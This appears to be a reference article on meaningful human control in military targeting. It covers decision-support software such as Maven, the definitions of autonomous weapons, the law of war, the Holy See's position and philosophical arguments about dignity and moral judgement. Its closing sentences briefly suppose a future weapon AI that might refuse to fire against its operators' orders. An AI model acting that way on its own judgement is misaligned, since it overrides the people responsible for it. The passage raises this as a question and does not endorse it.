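# Human judgement and meaningful human control in targeting decisions

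## How targeting decisions are made and where machines enter

A targeting decision determines whether a force may attack a particular person or object, with what weapon, when, and with how much expected harm to civilians. Militaries now use machines in these decisions. Some weapons select and attack targets on their own once a person switches them on, while some software only proposes targets and a person approves each attack. Governments, lawyers, religious bodies, soldiers and philosophers disagree over whether a human has to make the decision, and over what that person must know, do and be accountable for. Much of the dispute is about "meaningful human control", a phrase from 2013 for the demand that people have enough knowledge, time and power over an attack for it to be their own decision.

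### One attack, step by step

Armed forces divide targeting into phases, which differ slightly between doctrines. In a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) condense several published doctrines into four phases: setting goals, identifying targets and the means to attack them, carrying out the mission, and assessing the result. For targets that turn up during an operation, US forces use a finer sequence: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. Suppose an army is hunting for a rocket launcher that has been firing from somewhere near a small town.

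The search starts with sensors on aircraft and satellites, radar, and intercepted signals. In this case, a long vehicle under trees at the edge of the town deserves a closer look. Analysts used to find such things by going through images themselves. The US military's Maven Smart System now runs computer-vision algorithms over the imagery and highlights pictures for an analyst to review, according to *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps helped develop the system.

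Somebody then has to establish whether the vehicle is a launcher or, say, a timber lorry, and exactly where it stands. Staff turn more sensors on it and combine the reports until they have a positive identification and a location precise enough for a weapon. They keep watching, because if they lose the vehicle they will probably have to locate it again. Software helps with people as well as vehicles. Blanchard and Bruun describe reported systems that flag a person as a possible target because data on their daily habits correlate with data on others already under suspicion. Such a correlation is much weaker evidence than a clear picture of a launcher, though both can appear on the analyst's screen as a "target".

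Staff then check the launcher against the commander's guidance, the no-strike list and the rules of engagement, a force's own orders on when it may shoot. They also estimate how many civilians an attack would kill or injure. Some commentators think software could make these estimates more accurate, for instance by mapping the infrastructure on which civilians depend. Specialists also match a weapon to the target, since using a smaller warhead or waiting an hour can change how many civilians are killed or injured. One American start-up has advertised a chatbot for choosing the munition, purportedly trained on material that includes military doctrine and the law of war.

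A commander with the right authority then approves or refuses the attack. Maven transmits the request through the chain of command and on to the firing unit, but a person still has to approve it. The unit fires, and until the weapon lands somebody should watch for changes, such as a bus pulling up beside the launcher. Afterwards, analysts judge whether the weapon hit and whether to attack again, and Maven can store their assessments.

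In real operations, the phases often overlap or run in reverse order, and an aircraft that carries both sensors and weapons can go through most of them alone, with a much shorter approval process.

Software has already reduced the number of people needed for targeting. Probasco reports that roughly 20 people using Maven in the 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war with more than 2,000 staff. The study draws on interviews with people who built and used the system and on a visit to one exercise. It compares the cells' efficiency, not the soundness of their choices. Army leaders hope eventually to make a thousand decisions an hour, counting targets dismissed as well as targets chosen. If 20 people shared that load equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

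### Autonomous weapons and decision support

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. An old example is the US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends ships against incoming missiles. Once the crew switches it on, it fires at whatever matches its target profile, the sensor pattern it treats as a target. A profile can be a shape, a heat signature, a radar emission or, for Phalanx, the way an object approaches. People write the profile in advance and in general terms, and the weapon then applies it to particular objects.

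The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, warns in its advocacy paper *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* that users will probably not know who or what an autonomous weapon will strike, or when and where. The warning applies more to a drone that searches a wide area for hours than to Phalanx, whose crew has a fair idea of what it will shoot at.

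Both weapons nevertheless fall under the same definition. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, point out that the US government, the ICRC and many campaigners use substantially the same definition, which also covers missiles that home in on radar transmitters, and even landmines. It does not require artificial intelligence. Some governments have preferred narrower definitions. Until it revised its doctrine, the British defence ministry reserved the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which allowed it to say that it had no fully autonomous weapons. Lundgren and Wood object that such a definition settles a political question in advance. They would keep a broad base definition and add the details that matter for a given rule, such as which functions the machine performs and whether it attacks people or only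 objects.

A decision-support system, such as Maven, is software that proposes, ranks or describes targets while a person formally authorises each attack. According to *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), such systems take in many kinds of data, generate information suited to each user, let users build their own displays and reports, automate some of the steps that follow a decision, share a common picture, and connect directly to other military systems. Several of these functions shape what the person authorising an attack will see, though none of them fires a weapon.

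In practice, autonomous weapons and decision-support systems differ in how a mistake leads to harm. If an autonomous weapon misidentifies a civilian as a combatant, it attacks unless something stops it. If a decision-support system makes the same error, Blanchard and Bruun note, harm follows only when a person believes the output and acts on it. Safeguards for autonomous weapons therefore concentrate on limits that people set beforehand (types of target, area, duration) and on means of stopping the weapon. With decision-support systems, safety depends on whether users can challenge the output.

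One machine can belong to both categories. The American Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage a target the system has detected and selected, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages by itself. Both modes use the same hardware but differ in a setting and in the crew's orders.

### In, on and out of the loop

People often describe the human role in an attack by its place in a "loop", the cycle from detecting a target to firing at it. *Warfare* (2026), a reference entry on lethal autonomous weapons, gives the usual three labels. With a human in the loop, the weapon, like a pistol, cannot work until a person acts. With a human on the loop, the machine does some things by itself but a person can step in, as a driver can override cruise control. With a human out of the loop, the weapon selects and engages targets without human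 intervention once someone has activated it.

The boundaries between these categories are not always clear. The entry gives the example of a sentry gun that fires at anything moving within a set area. *Warfare* places it out of the loop because it selects and engages targets by itself, even though a commander can turn it off. Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome, which intercepts rockets, are also hard to classify because a person may be able to intervene, but the machine reacts far faster. The entry equates "on the loop" with semi-autonomous weapons, whereas the US definition counts a weapon that an operator supervises and can override as autonomous if it can select and engage targets without further input.

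A larger weakness of the labels is that they depend only on whether a human has to act, not on what that person knew or could have done. A captain who switches on Phalanx in open sea, with no friendly or civilian aircraft nearby, is out of the loop but has already settled almost everything of moral or legal interest about what the gun will hit. Yet an officer counts as in the loop when approving a name from a list after a minute's look, with no access to the data behind it, even though that officer may have decided very little. Blanchard and Bruun argue that when operators passively approve recommendations, a decision-support system becomes an autonomous weapon in practice. It is hard to establish from the evidence how often that has happened in recent wars.

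Lundgren and Wood suggest describing autonomy separately for each function in the sequence from find to assess. In their view, a machine that tracks a vehicle a person has already identified raises fewer worries than one that finds the target for a person to track. The loop labels can hide this difference because a person takes part in both cases.

### What the law asks of the person deciding

International humanitarian law (IHL) governs conduct in armed conflict. Its main rules on attacks appear in Additional Protocol I of 1977, a supplement to the Geneva Conventions. The United States and Israel are among the states that have not joined the Protocol, but the ICRC regards the core rules as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined.

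Distinction (Articles 48, 51 and 52) requires forces to direct attacks only at military targets and never at civilians or civilian objects. Civilians lose this protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. An object is a military target if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. If attackers doubt whether a person is a civilian, they must presume that the person is one (Article 50). Article 41 also forbids attacks on people who are surrendering or are too badly wounded to defend themselves.

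The proportionality rule (Articles 51 and 57) forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The rule on precautions (Article 57) requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, and to choose means and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. Attackers must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

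Under the Martens clause (Article 1, paragraph 2), civilians and combatants in cases not covered by a treaty remain protected by established custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". The clause does not provide a test for judging individual strikes, and lawyers disagree about how much it can prohibit on its own.

Distinction is partly a matter of classification, or identifying what a thing is. Sensors can often do this, for example by recognising a launcher's shape or a radar's emissions. But distinction also depends on how a thing is being used and what a person is doing. The same building may be a home in the morning and a firing position in the afternoon, and somebody has to judge whether a person is taking part in the fighting or trying to surrender.

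Proportionality is entirely a matter of evaluation. If four people live in the house beside the launcher, software may estimate that number correctly without settling whether an attack is lawful, because the law does not specify how many civilian deaths a given military advantage can justify. An attack that kills all four may be lawful if the launcher is about to fire on a crowded city, but may be a crime if the launcher has run out of rockets and a ceasefire begins tonight. *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* (2026), an article in the *International Review of the Red Cross*, develops the concern that heavy reliance on computational models will crowd out this contextual and qualitative judgement. Precautions involve both technical work and evaluation, because checking a location is largely technical while deciding what is "feasible" is not. Interpreting humanity or public conscience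 under the Martens clause is clearly evaluative.

According to Blanchard and Bruun, states broadly accept that automated tools may inform and even implement parts of these judgements, within limits. Those limits depend partly on when the person makes the legal assessment. The user of an autonomous weapon makes it before switching the weapon on, so it can become outdated if the weapon operates for long or the surroundings change. With decision support, the person judges each attack as it comes up, but there is doubt about whether the judgement is really their own.

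### From air defence to the United Nations

Weapons that engage targets automatically predate the debate about them. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that in the 1980s the US military fielded Patriot and the naval system Aegis, both of which could engage incoming aircraft and missiles automatically when operators activated that function. Incoming missiles left little time for any other response.

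Policy came much later. In Directive 3000.09 of November 2012, the US Department of Defense (DoD, 2012) required designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not specify how much human involvement is needed, and its exclusions include mines and cyber operations. DoD (2023) kept the phrase when it reissued the directive. Article 36, a British campaign group named after the Protocol's article on legal reviews of new weapons, proposed in 2013 that states require "meaningful human control".

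In the same year governments took the subject to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a United Nations framework treaty in force since 1983. Each of its protocols bans or restricts a type of weapon. Protocol IV, for example, banned blinding lasers before their use had spread. The treaty's 128 parties, which include Russia, Ukraine, Israel and the United States, decide by consensus, so in practice one determined government can block a proposal by objecting. Any text that passes therefore has at least the acquiescence of the major military powers taking part, but it also tends to be limited to what the most reluctant of them will accept.

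The parties held informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016, then set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which began work in 2017. In 2019 the Group completed a list of eleven guiding principles, which the parties endorsed. Under these principles, IHL applies fully to autonomous weapons, and humans remain responsible for decisions to use them because accountability cannot be transferred to machines. The principle added that year concerns human-machine interaction, which may take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life. The principles are not legally binding, and they set no minimum for what a person must know or be able to do. The Group's subject was lethal autonomous weapons, so software like Maven, where a person approves each strike, fell largely outside its work.

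## Why religious bodies say the decision to kill belongs to human conscience

The CCW's 2019 guiding principles keep humans responsible for decisions to use autonomous weapons, but give little reason why a human should make the decision to kill. The fullest religious answer comes from the Holy See, the central government of the Catholic Church, which is a party to the CCW. It holds that a decision to kill requires moral judgement, which only a person can exercise. If that is right, a machine should not replace a soldier in making that decision, even if it makes fewer mistakes.

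### Judgement and calculation

Pope Leo XIV made this argument in his first encyclical, the Vatican's *Magnifica Humanitas*, which he signed on 15 May 2026. An encyclical is among the most significant teaching documents a pope can issue, according to JURIST's *Pope Leo XIV urges regulation of AI weapons*. Catholics owe it serious respect, but it has no legal force for states.

The encyclical's central passage on this question is in paragraph 198, where Pope Leo writes that moral judgement is more than calculation because it involves conscience, personal responsibility and "the recognition of the other as a person". He concludes that "it is not permissible to entrust lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions to artificial systems". The United States Conference of Catholic Bishops (USCCB) quotes the paragraph in its commentary on the encyclical and war.

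In the earlier example of a rocket launcher beside a house with four people in it, an officer who reads the software's estimate of deaths may feel uneasy and look again, which is roughly what Leo means by conscience. The officer also knows that somebody may later demand an explanation. And the officer can think of the four as people, each with a life to lose, not only as a number to weigh against the launcher.

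Leo returned to this last point in an address on 30 October 2026. He warned that a person put on a target list risks becoming a mere set of data, according to TVN24's *Papież apeluje o "rozbrojenie" sztucznej inteligencji. "Istnieje niebezpieczeństwo*. He made the same complaint about border-control databases. Decision-support software often produces target lists, so Leo's worry extends beyond weapons that fire by themselves.

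The argument depends on a claim about what machines are. In the October address Leo said that AI has no body or experiences, feels neither joy nor pain, and does not know what love or responsibility means. The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on AI from two Vatican departments, rejects as "functionalist" the view that the human mind is a kind of computation, which implies that a sufficiently good machine might also be able to judge morally. The note says that even a future system that appeared truly intelligent "would still remain functional in nature". It derives this from a Christian account of the person as a unity of body and soul, and readers who do not share that account have little reason to accept the conclusion.

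Such readers could still accept the weaker claim that present machines have no conscience and cannot answer for what they do. But that claim would leave the prohibition open to revision as machines improve, and the Holy See wants a permanent one.

### Effective, self-aware and responsible control

Pope Leo writes that the decision to use lethal force "cannot be delegated to opaque or automated processes" and must stay under "effective, self-aware and responsible human control" (quoted in Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War*, 2026). Having a human present is not enough to meet this standard. "Opaque" processes presumably include software whose users cannot find out why it proposed a strike.

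The Holy See explained more fully what these adjectives mean in practice in a working paper for the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, in Geneva in November 2026. According to a detailed account from the Vatican's news service, carried by the Latin American Catholic information network RIIAL, the Holy See says that whoever authorises force must consider the context, the limits of the system and the foreseeable consequences. The means of control must keep working when communications deteriorate. Screens and procedures must give people enough time and a real opportunity to question a recommendation and refuse to use force. Where the pace of operations makes that impossible, the Holy See does not count nominal supervision as control. Those who design, train, authorise and use the technology must all answer for it, with documented roles and operating logs to show who did what.

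By this standard, the officer who approves a name after a minute's look has not controlled the strike. The demand about communications is harder to apply. A force could perhaps meet it with a weapon that aborts its mission when it loses contact, but a weapon that keeps selecting people after an enemy has jammed its radio link seems unable to meet it. Jamming is one of the main reasons armed forces want such weapons.

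### How the position developed

The Holy See raised the subject of autonomous weapons in Geneva in 2013, the year the CCW took it up. In *Statement by H.E. Archbishop Silvano M. Tomasi*, Tomasi (2013) told the treaty's parties that autonomous weapons and drones, although distinct, "share much the same humanitarian implications". Because a person flies an armed drone and decides when it fires, Tomasi's concern extended beyond machines that choose their targets to killing at a distance.

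By the Sixth Review Conference in December 2021, human supervision had become a central concern. The Holy See submitted a working paper on turning ethical concerns into a "normative and operational framework" for lethal autonomous weapons. Its representative John Putzer told the conference that "only humans are able to see the results of their actions" and to understand how causes lead to effects, according to Vatican News' *Holy See urges international agreement on killer robots* (2021). By "see the results", Putzer presumably meant understanding what a missile strike has done to the people inside a building, since software can detect whether the building was hit. The Vatican's ambassador in Geneva also argued that year that moral judgement is "more than a complex collection of algorithms" and that nobody can program it into a machine, according to National Catholic Register's *Vatican Again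 Calls for a Moratorium on Killer Robots*.

Machines do select among options, so these statements left unclear what machines lack. Pope Francis addressed this in a speech at the G7 summit in Italy on 14 June 2024, which the Vatican published as *An exciting and fearsome tool* (Francis, 2024). He said that a machine makes technical choices among several possibilities, using either well-defined criteria or statistical inference, whereas people "not only choose, but in their hearts are capable of deciding", as Independent Catholic News reports. He connected the capacity to decide with wisdom and with *phronesis*, the ancient Greek term for practical intelligence about how to act.

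Two months later Archbishop Ettore Balestrero took the distinction between a choice and a decision to the Group of Governmental Experts. *Святий Престол* (Коцур, 2024) reports him saying that an ethical decision takes account of an action's results and also of the values at stake and the duties that follow from them. On this account, a weapon that picks whichever of three vehicles best matches a target profile has made a choice but not a decision, because it has not considered whether anyone ought to attack that vehicle.

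A commander could answer that they made the decision before switching the weapon on, when they judged that anything matching the profile in that area during the next hour would be a legitimate target. Balestrero's definition does not exclude this answer, but whether it holds seems to depend on how well the commander could foresee what the weapon would meet, which is easy enough at sea and much harder in a town. Francis's best-known sentence on the subject, "no machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being", is stricter. If "choose" refers to the technical act that Francis described, machines may not select human targets even within limits that a person has set.

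*Antiqua et Nova*, which Francis approved in January 2025, repeated that sentence in a formal teaching document. A note from Vatican departments ranks below an encyclical, though papal approval makes it more than the opinion of its drafters. The note also argued that autonomous weapons make war easier to wage, which weakens the principle that war must be a last resort and may start an arms race. It described the step from machines that kill precisely to machines capable of large-scale destruction as a small one. These are empirical claims that could prove wrong without affecting the argument about conscience. A state might field autonomous weapons, fight no more often than before, and still violate the rule that Leo later laid down.

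The Holy See's diplomatic request has changed less than the reasoning behind it. The Star's *Vatican presses world leaders at UN to work on rules* (2023) reports that the Vatican's foreign minister, Archbishop Paul Gallagher, called at the United Nations in September 2023 for talks on a binding treaty and a moratorium until they finished. Balestrero asked for an immediate moratorium in August 2024. Crux's *Holy See renews call for moratorium on AI weapons development* (2026) reports that the Holy See did so again in February 2026 at the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating forum in Geneva that includes all the nuclear powers. Such speeches and working papers state the Holy See's diplomatic positions. They apply Church teaching, but Catholics need not treat each proposal in them as doctrine.

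### Why obeying the law of war does not settle the matter

In its November 2026 paper, the Holy See calls compliance with IHL indispensable but insufficient, because even perfect compliance by an autonomous weapon and its users would not settle the prior question of whether it is legitimate to delegate lethal force at all.

The paper cites the Martens clause for legal support, under which conduct can offend against the dictates of public conscience even if it breaks no express rule. The Vatican's mission to the UN had already made a similar argument. Catholic Review quotes it on behaviour that is not explicitly prohibited but remains "forbidden by the dictates of morality, by spiritual values, experience and soldierly virtues".

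It is less clear how anyone could establish what public conscience dictates. In a 2024 statement, the Holy See cited an international conference on autonomous weapons, held in Vienna that April, as a sign of a growing public conscience that governments cannot ignore. This is thin evidence, because people who attend a conference on the ethics of a weapon are more likely than others to be worried about it. If "conscience" means moral truth rather than prevailing opinion, attendance is irrelevant. The clause gives the Holy See a basis in treaty law for raising its moral argument, but the Holy See still has to persuade others on moral grounds.

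The November paper makes a second legal argument, this time within IHL, and a secular lawyer can agree with much of it. The Holy See points out that proportionality and unnecessary suffering are concepts that require interpretation, good faith and prudence, which it regards as human virtues with no substitute. It therefore argues that nobody can apply IHL properly without human judgement. The paper also lists practical dangers, among them biased data, cyberattacks, and opposing algorithms that interact in unforeseen ways and escalate a conflict too fast for people to stop it.

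Besides the moratorium and a binding agreement, the Holy See asks for a clear prohibition on systems that select human beings as targets and on systems likely to cause incidental casualties. Phalanx, when used on the open sea, selects objects and endangers no bystanders, so it would seem to fall outside both categories. The Holy See therefore appears to leave room for some autonomy in defence against objects, though whether the moratorium would cover Phalanx depends on what counts as a "lethal" autonomous weapon.

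The Holy See does not oppose military or security uses of AI in general. Its paper welcomes AI that protects civilians, gives early warning of attacks or helps to verify arms-control agreements. When Leo XIV says that AI must be "disarmed", he means that people should free it from "logics that turn it into an instrument of domination, exclusion and death" (Leo XIV, 2026, *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV*). In the same address, he said that he was not offering technical answers and did not wish to replace experts.

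### Is the objection to autonomy or to war?

Many of these complaints could be made about modern war in general. In its November paper, quoted in Payne's *Vatican To UN Weapons Conference*, the Holy See charges that AI has made war "faster and more impersonal", partly by "reducing victims to data". But an artillery crew firing at map coordinates does not recognise anyone as a person either, and sailors who launch a cruise missile may never learn who was in the building. If killing requires recognising the other as a person, much lawful killing by humans does not meet that requirement. Tomasi's remarks about drones suggest that the Holy See has long been aware of this.

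The Holy See would probably not be embarrassed that its argument against impersonal war also condemns howitzers, because it wants less war as well as fewer autonomous weapons. But that argument is of little use to a government already at war that is deciding what to do about its drones. A narrower objection, about the decision to attack, does distinguish drones from howitzers and is easier to defend. When a howitzer fires, somebody has decided to attack that place at that moment and could have refused, but when a drone searches a wide area and picks its own target, perhaps nobody has considered that target.

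Just war theory, a tradition with roots in Saint Augustine, sets conditions for going to war and limits on how to fight. In paragraph 192 of the encyclical, Leo calls it "outdated" and objects that people have "all too often" used it to justify any kind of war, though he keeps an exception for "self-defense in the strictest sense" (Angelus News, 2026). Yet the Catechism of 1992, the Church's official summary of its doctrine, lists strict conditions for defence by military force and identifies them as the traditional elements of just war doctrine. *Antiqua et Nova* uses one of these conditions, last resort, to criticise autonomous weapons.

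The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because Leo objects to excuses for starting wars, whereas the argument about targeting relies on the tradition's rules for how to fight, from which distinction and proportionality partly descend. *The Pope's Historic Encyclical* (Cusimano Love, 2026) presents the encyclical as a call for everyone to take part in building peace, which fits that reading. Still, by calling the theory outdated, Leo makes it harder for Catholic officers and lawyers to use its vocabulary when they argue for restraint in a particular strike.

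Strict self-defence is also the hardest case for Leo's rule. A small country under invasion might save many of its people with weapons that select enemy soldiers by themselves. Paragraph 198 contains no exception for a just defender. Anyone who accepts the rule must therefore accept that defenders who obey it may sometimes lose lives they could have saved, unless autonomous weapons turn out to protect people less well than human soldiers do.

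Elsewhere in the same paragraph Leo favours instilling values in AI. He can do so without contradicting his claim that moral judgement cannot become calculation, provided the values work as restraints. Engineers could build a weapon designed not to fire near a hospital, and that restraint would reflect a value people hold without the weapon having judged anything. But the better such restraints become, the more often they will prevent an attack that a tired or angry soldier would have carried out. A defender of autonomous weapons can then ask why Leo trusts a machine to withhold force but never to use it. His best reply is probably that killing is irreversible, while a commander can usually reconsider a strike that did not happen.

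### Other churches and faiths

Other religious groups have taken a position similar to the Catholic one. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, notes that Christian, Buddhist and Muslim groups joined an interfaith statement on autonomous weapons in 2023. Their agreement is some evidence that the concern does not depend on Catholic doctrine about body and soul, since Buddhists in particular hold quite different views of the person. It does not show what most Buddhists or Muslims think, because neither religion has an office comparable to the papacy and a group that signs a joint statement commits only itself. Judaism has no such office either, and rabbis argue such questions from legal texts and precedent.

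The World Council of Churches, a fellowship of several hundred mainly Protestant and Orthodox churches, has also called for a ban. It can speak for its governing bodies and urge its member churches to act, but it cannot require them to.

Some Christians accept more autonomy than Leo does. In 2019 the public-policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, published *Artificial Intelligence: An Evangelical Statement of Principles*. Its signatories apply just war principles and love of neighbour to military AI, and think it may reduce loss of life and better protect non-combatants. They agree with the Holy See that nobody can delegate moral culpability to a machine. For lethal action, however, they ask for human "oversight or review", even when AI carries out the attack. A supervisor who watches an autonomous weapon and can stop it might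 satisfy them. The statement binds only its signatories, and Southern Baptist congregations govern themselves.

The evangelical signatories and Pope Leo therefore agree that a person must answer for a killing. The signatories can allow a machine to select the target if a responsible person oversees the attack, but Leo also requires that a person make the lethal decision.

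## Philosophers on dignity, respect and moral judgement in killing by machine

Pope Leo's rule depends partly on a Christian account of the person. Several philosophers and lawyers defend a similar rule on secular grounds, and their claim is clearest in a case where the machine makes no mistakes. Suppose a drone searching a valley finds an enemy soldier in uniform, alone, carrying ammunition along a path, then correctly identifies the soldier and fires. A human sniper could lawfully have taken the same shot, so if this killing is wrong, the reason cannot be a legal error or a civilian death.

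Most popular objections to autonomous weapons do not cover this case, because they concern faults that engineers might one day fix. In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), Purves, Jenkins and Strawser wanted objections that would still hold if those faults were fixed. According to Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015), they thought the existing objections tended to be merely contingent. Most of the arguments about the soldier on the path are "deontological", meaning that they concern what people owe one another, whatever the results.

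### A considered decision about each life

In *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, Asaro (2012) argues from the human rights to life and due process, which prohibit arbitrary killing even in war. A killing is arbitrary unless someone has determined that it is justified in that particular case. This requires interpreting rules, weighing things that have no fixed value, and remaining open to challenge, as a judge does. Asaro holds that only humans can do that. A commander can delegate the authority to kill to a subordinate, who then bears responsibility for using it, but a machine cannot bear responsibility and so cannot receive the authority. Asaro concludes that every use of lethal force requires "an informed and considered human decision" about the lives at stake.

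Asaro separates the question of whether a machine could apply the law as well as a soldier from the question of whether it should. A program that convicted the right people more often than juries do would still deny defendants something, however well it performed. If a machine ever distinguishes civilians from combatants better than any soldier, Asaro would have it advise the soldier. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks accuracy settles the matter, but it does not help when there is no time to consult a person or no working radio link.

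Asaro's comparison with a court is less convincing. Defendants get a hearing because their guilt is in question, but nobody accuses the soldier on the path of anything. IHL allows an enemy to kill combatants because they are combatants, even while they sleep, without considering whether each one deserves it. The comparison is more convincing for civilians who may be taking part in the fighting. Under ICRC guidance, an attacker has to judge whether such a person's act would directly cause enough military harm and whether the person means it to support one side against the other. The comparison fits police work better still, since officers may normally shoot only because of what a particular person is doing.

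Heyns (2013), in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, extended the argument explicitly to enemy fighters. Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who then held that UN post, asked whether it might be inherently wrong to let machines decide whom to kill, even if they obeyed the law and saved lives on average. He believed that a human being "somewhere" has to take the decision and "internalize" the cost of each life lost. In support, he pointed out that after two world wars, the people who had taken the central military decisions founded the United Nations. But some of those leaders had ordered the bombing of cities despite whatever they felt about the deaths.

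The requirement that a human decide "somewhere" is also easy to meet. The officer who orders an artillery barrage meets it, so Heyns's version does not rule out artillery, and the officer who launches the drone may meet it too. Mines do not meet it, because nobody decides anything when a person steps on one. Heyns accepts this and counts the lack of a human decision among the reasons states banned anti-personnel mines.

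Heyns first located the wrong in the absence of a human decision-maker, but in later work he located it in what is done to the victim. Renic and Schwarz, in *Crimes of Dispassion*, quote his complaint that people attacked by a machine have no avenue, "futile or not", of appealing to the enemy's humanity. As it stands, this objection applies too broadly, because a soldier under shellfire or shot from behind by a sniper has no such avenue either.

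The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher argued in 2016 that opponents of autonomous weapons stretch the idea of dignity too far, because a person under attack loses the same things whether or not the aircraft has a pilot. Renic and Schwarz answer that the offence lies in how the attackers chose the target rather than in what the missile does to the body. Their answer has some merit. If a government jails someone without trial, the prisoner has a real complaint even if the evidence would have persuaded any court. But the prisoner was entitled to a trial, and Birnbacher disagrees with Renic and Schwarz about whether a targeted soldier is entitled to anyone's consideration.

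Sharkey (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, reviewed these criticisms and advised opponents of autonomous weapons not to rely on dignity alone, partly because the concept is so ambiguous. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* calls Asaro's position "Prohibitionism" and leaves open whether such weapons could meet a basic standard of respect under some conditions.

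### Respect between enemies

In *Robots and Respect* (2016), the Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow tried to say more exactly what the soldier on the path is owed. He borrows from the American philosopher Thomas Nagel, who held that the rules of war express respect for persons. On Nagel's view, anything I do to someone intentionally must be aimed at that person "as a subject", and the person should be able to recognise this. Attackers therefore stand in a relation to the people they attack, even while trying to kill them. An attacker who asks whether someone is a civilian already treats that person as someone who might have a right to be left alone. Sparrow argues that when a machine chooses the target, no person asks this question and in a sense nobody decides whether the soldier should live, so both the relation and the respect are missing.

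Sparrow then raises the objection himself. The machine is not an agent, so it is probably better to think of it as a tool, and in that case the relation holds between the soldier and the officer who launched it. The officer does not know whom the weapon will kill, but the same is usually true of a cruise missile, and when soldiers lay a mine, it is not yet determined whom it will kill. If respect is possible with those weapons, Sparrow sees no clear reason why it would be impossible with a drone. He adds that the comparison may instead make people more uneasy about missiles and mines.

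Advocates of autonomous weapons praise their capacity to make complex decisions without help. But Sparrow notes that the greater this capacity, the harder it is to believe that the weapon merely passes on an officer's intention.

Sparrow falls back on an argument from convention. Mutilating a corpse causes no suffering, yet it is a war crime because of the contempt it expresses, and what counts as mutilation depends partly on how people understand it at the time. Surveys find strong public hostility to robots authorised to kill. Sparrow takes this as evidence that sending a machine to kill someone now expresses contempt for that person's humanity, much as mutilating the body would. He admits that this makes the case "much weaker than critics might prefer", but he thinks it is strong enough to justify a treaty.

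Sparrow's fallback, which relies on convention, is weaker in two ways. First, conventions change, and a public that has lived with such weapons for twenty years may stop seeing their use as contemptuous. Second, people may dislike killer robots because they think robots make mistakes, or because they have an unexamined feeling that nobody is in charge. If so, their hostility does not establish a convention about respect in the way that customs about the dead do. But the fallback is the only version of the argument that applies to the drone in the valley and not to artillery, since few people today regard shelling as an insult.

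Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, look for a difference between killing by humans and killing by machines that does not depend on public feeling. They admit that critics have struggled to explain why the difference matters when the target is a combatant. They suggest that soldiers give up their right not to be attacked only to other human combatants, who can understand the value of a life and who run the same moral risks. On this view, a gunner meets both conditions, but an officer cannot transfer the permission to a robot, and one who tries breaks an unspoken contract between soldiers. However, no soldier was ever shown this contract, and many soldiers are conscripts. It is hard to show that the contract excludes robots without appealing to the discomfort it was supposed to explain.

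### Moral judgement and the right reasons

One of two objections from Purves and colleagues is that nobody can write moral judgement down as a set of rules. Moral principles have exceptions, which have exceptions of their own, and knowing which consideration matters in a new situation takes a sensitivity that no list of rules can replace. They point out that even philosophers who believe in firm moral principles, such as followers of Kant, agree that applying them takes judgement. A machine that follows rules will therefore sometimes act wrongly where a decent person would not, even if it never misidentifies a vehicle or misses its target.

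Sparrow makes a related point about machines that refer morally hard cases to a human. To identify those cases, the machine would need much the same judgement it was supposed to lack, so we cannot rely on it to refer the right cases if we do not trust its answers.

The objection from rules is weaker now than when it was made, because it was aimed at software in which programmers spell out each step. Engineers now train targeting software on examples, as Renic and Schwarz themselves stress, and today's language models can discuss exceptions to moral rules that nobody wrote down for them. A system that discusses exceptions well may still act badly on a battlefield, and one trained on examples can fail in ways its makers did not expect, but these are problems of reliability. If machines come to judge moral cases as well as good officers do, the argument that they cannot do so fails, and Purves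 and colleagues would have to rely on their other objection.

That objection concerns motives. A racist might join an army in order to kill people of a certain race, yet kill only lawful targets in a just war. Most people think something is wrong with this soldier's conduct, although it breaks no rule. A sociopath might follow every order and every law but be unmoved by the human lives at stake. Most people would not want an army to recruit sociopaths as a matter of policy, even very accurate ones. Purves and colleagues think that a machine resembles the sociopath because it can do the right thing but not for the right reasons. Acting for a reason involves treating something as a reason, and they doubt that artificial intelligence can have that attitude.

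A more intelligent machine would not obviously escape this objection. Jenkins and Purves (2016), in *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI*, note the plausible view that robots will lack capacities, such as empathy, that human moral decisions require. A model might give excellent reasons for sparing a wounded enemy without any of those reasons mattering to it. Others expect machines to respond to reasons in at least a practical sense. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that a robot able to tell friend from foe should be able to interpret and respond to human blame. If a machine one day did care about the lives at stake, this objection would lapse too, but it would be strange to keep calling the machine a weapon. It might refuse to fire, and people would have to ask whether they may send it to war at all.

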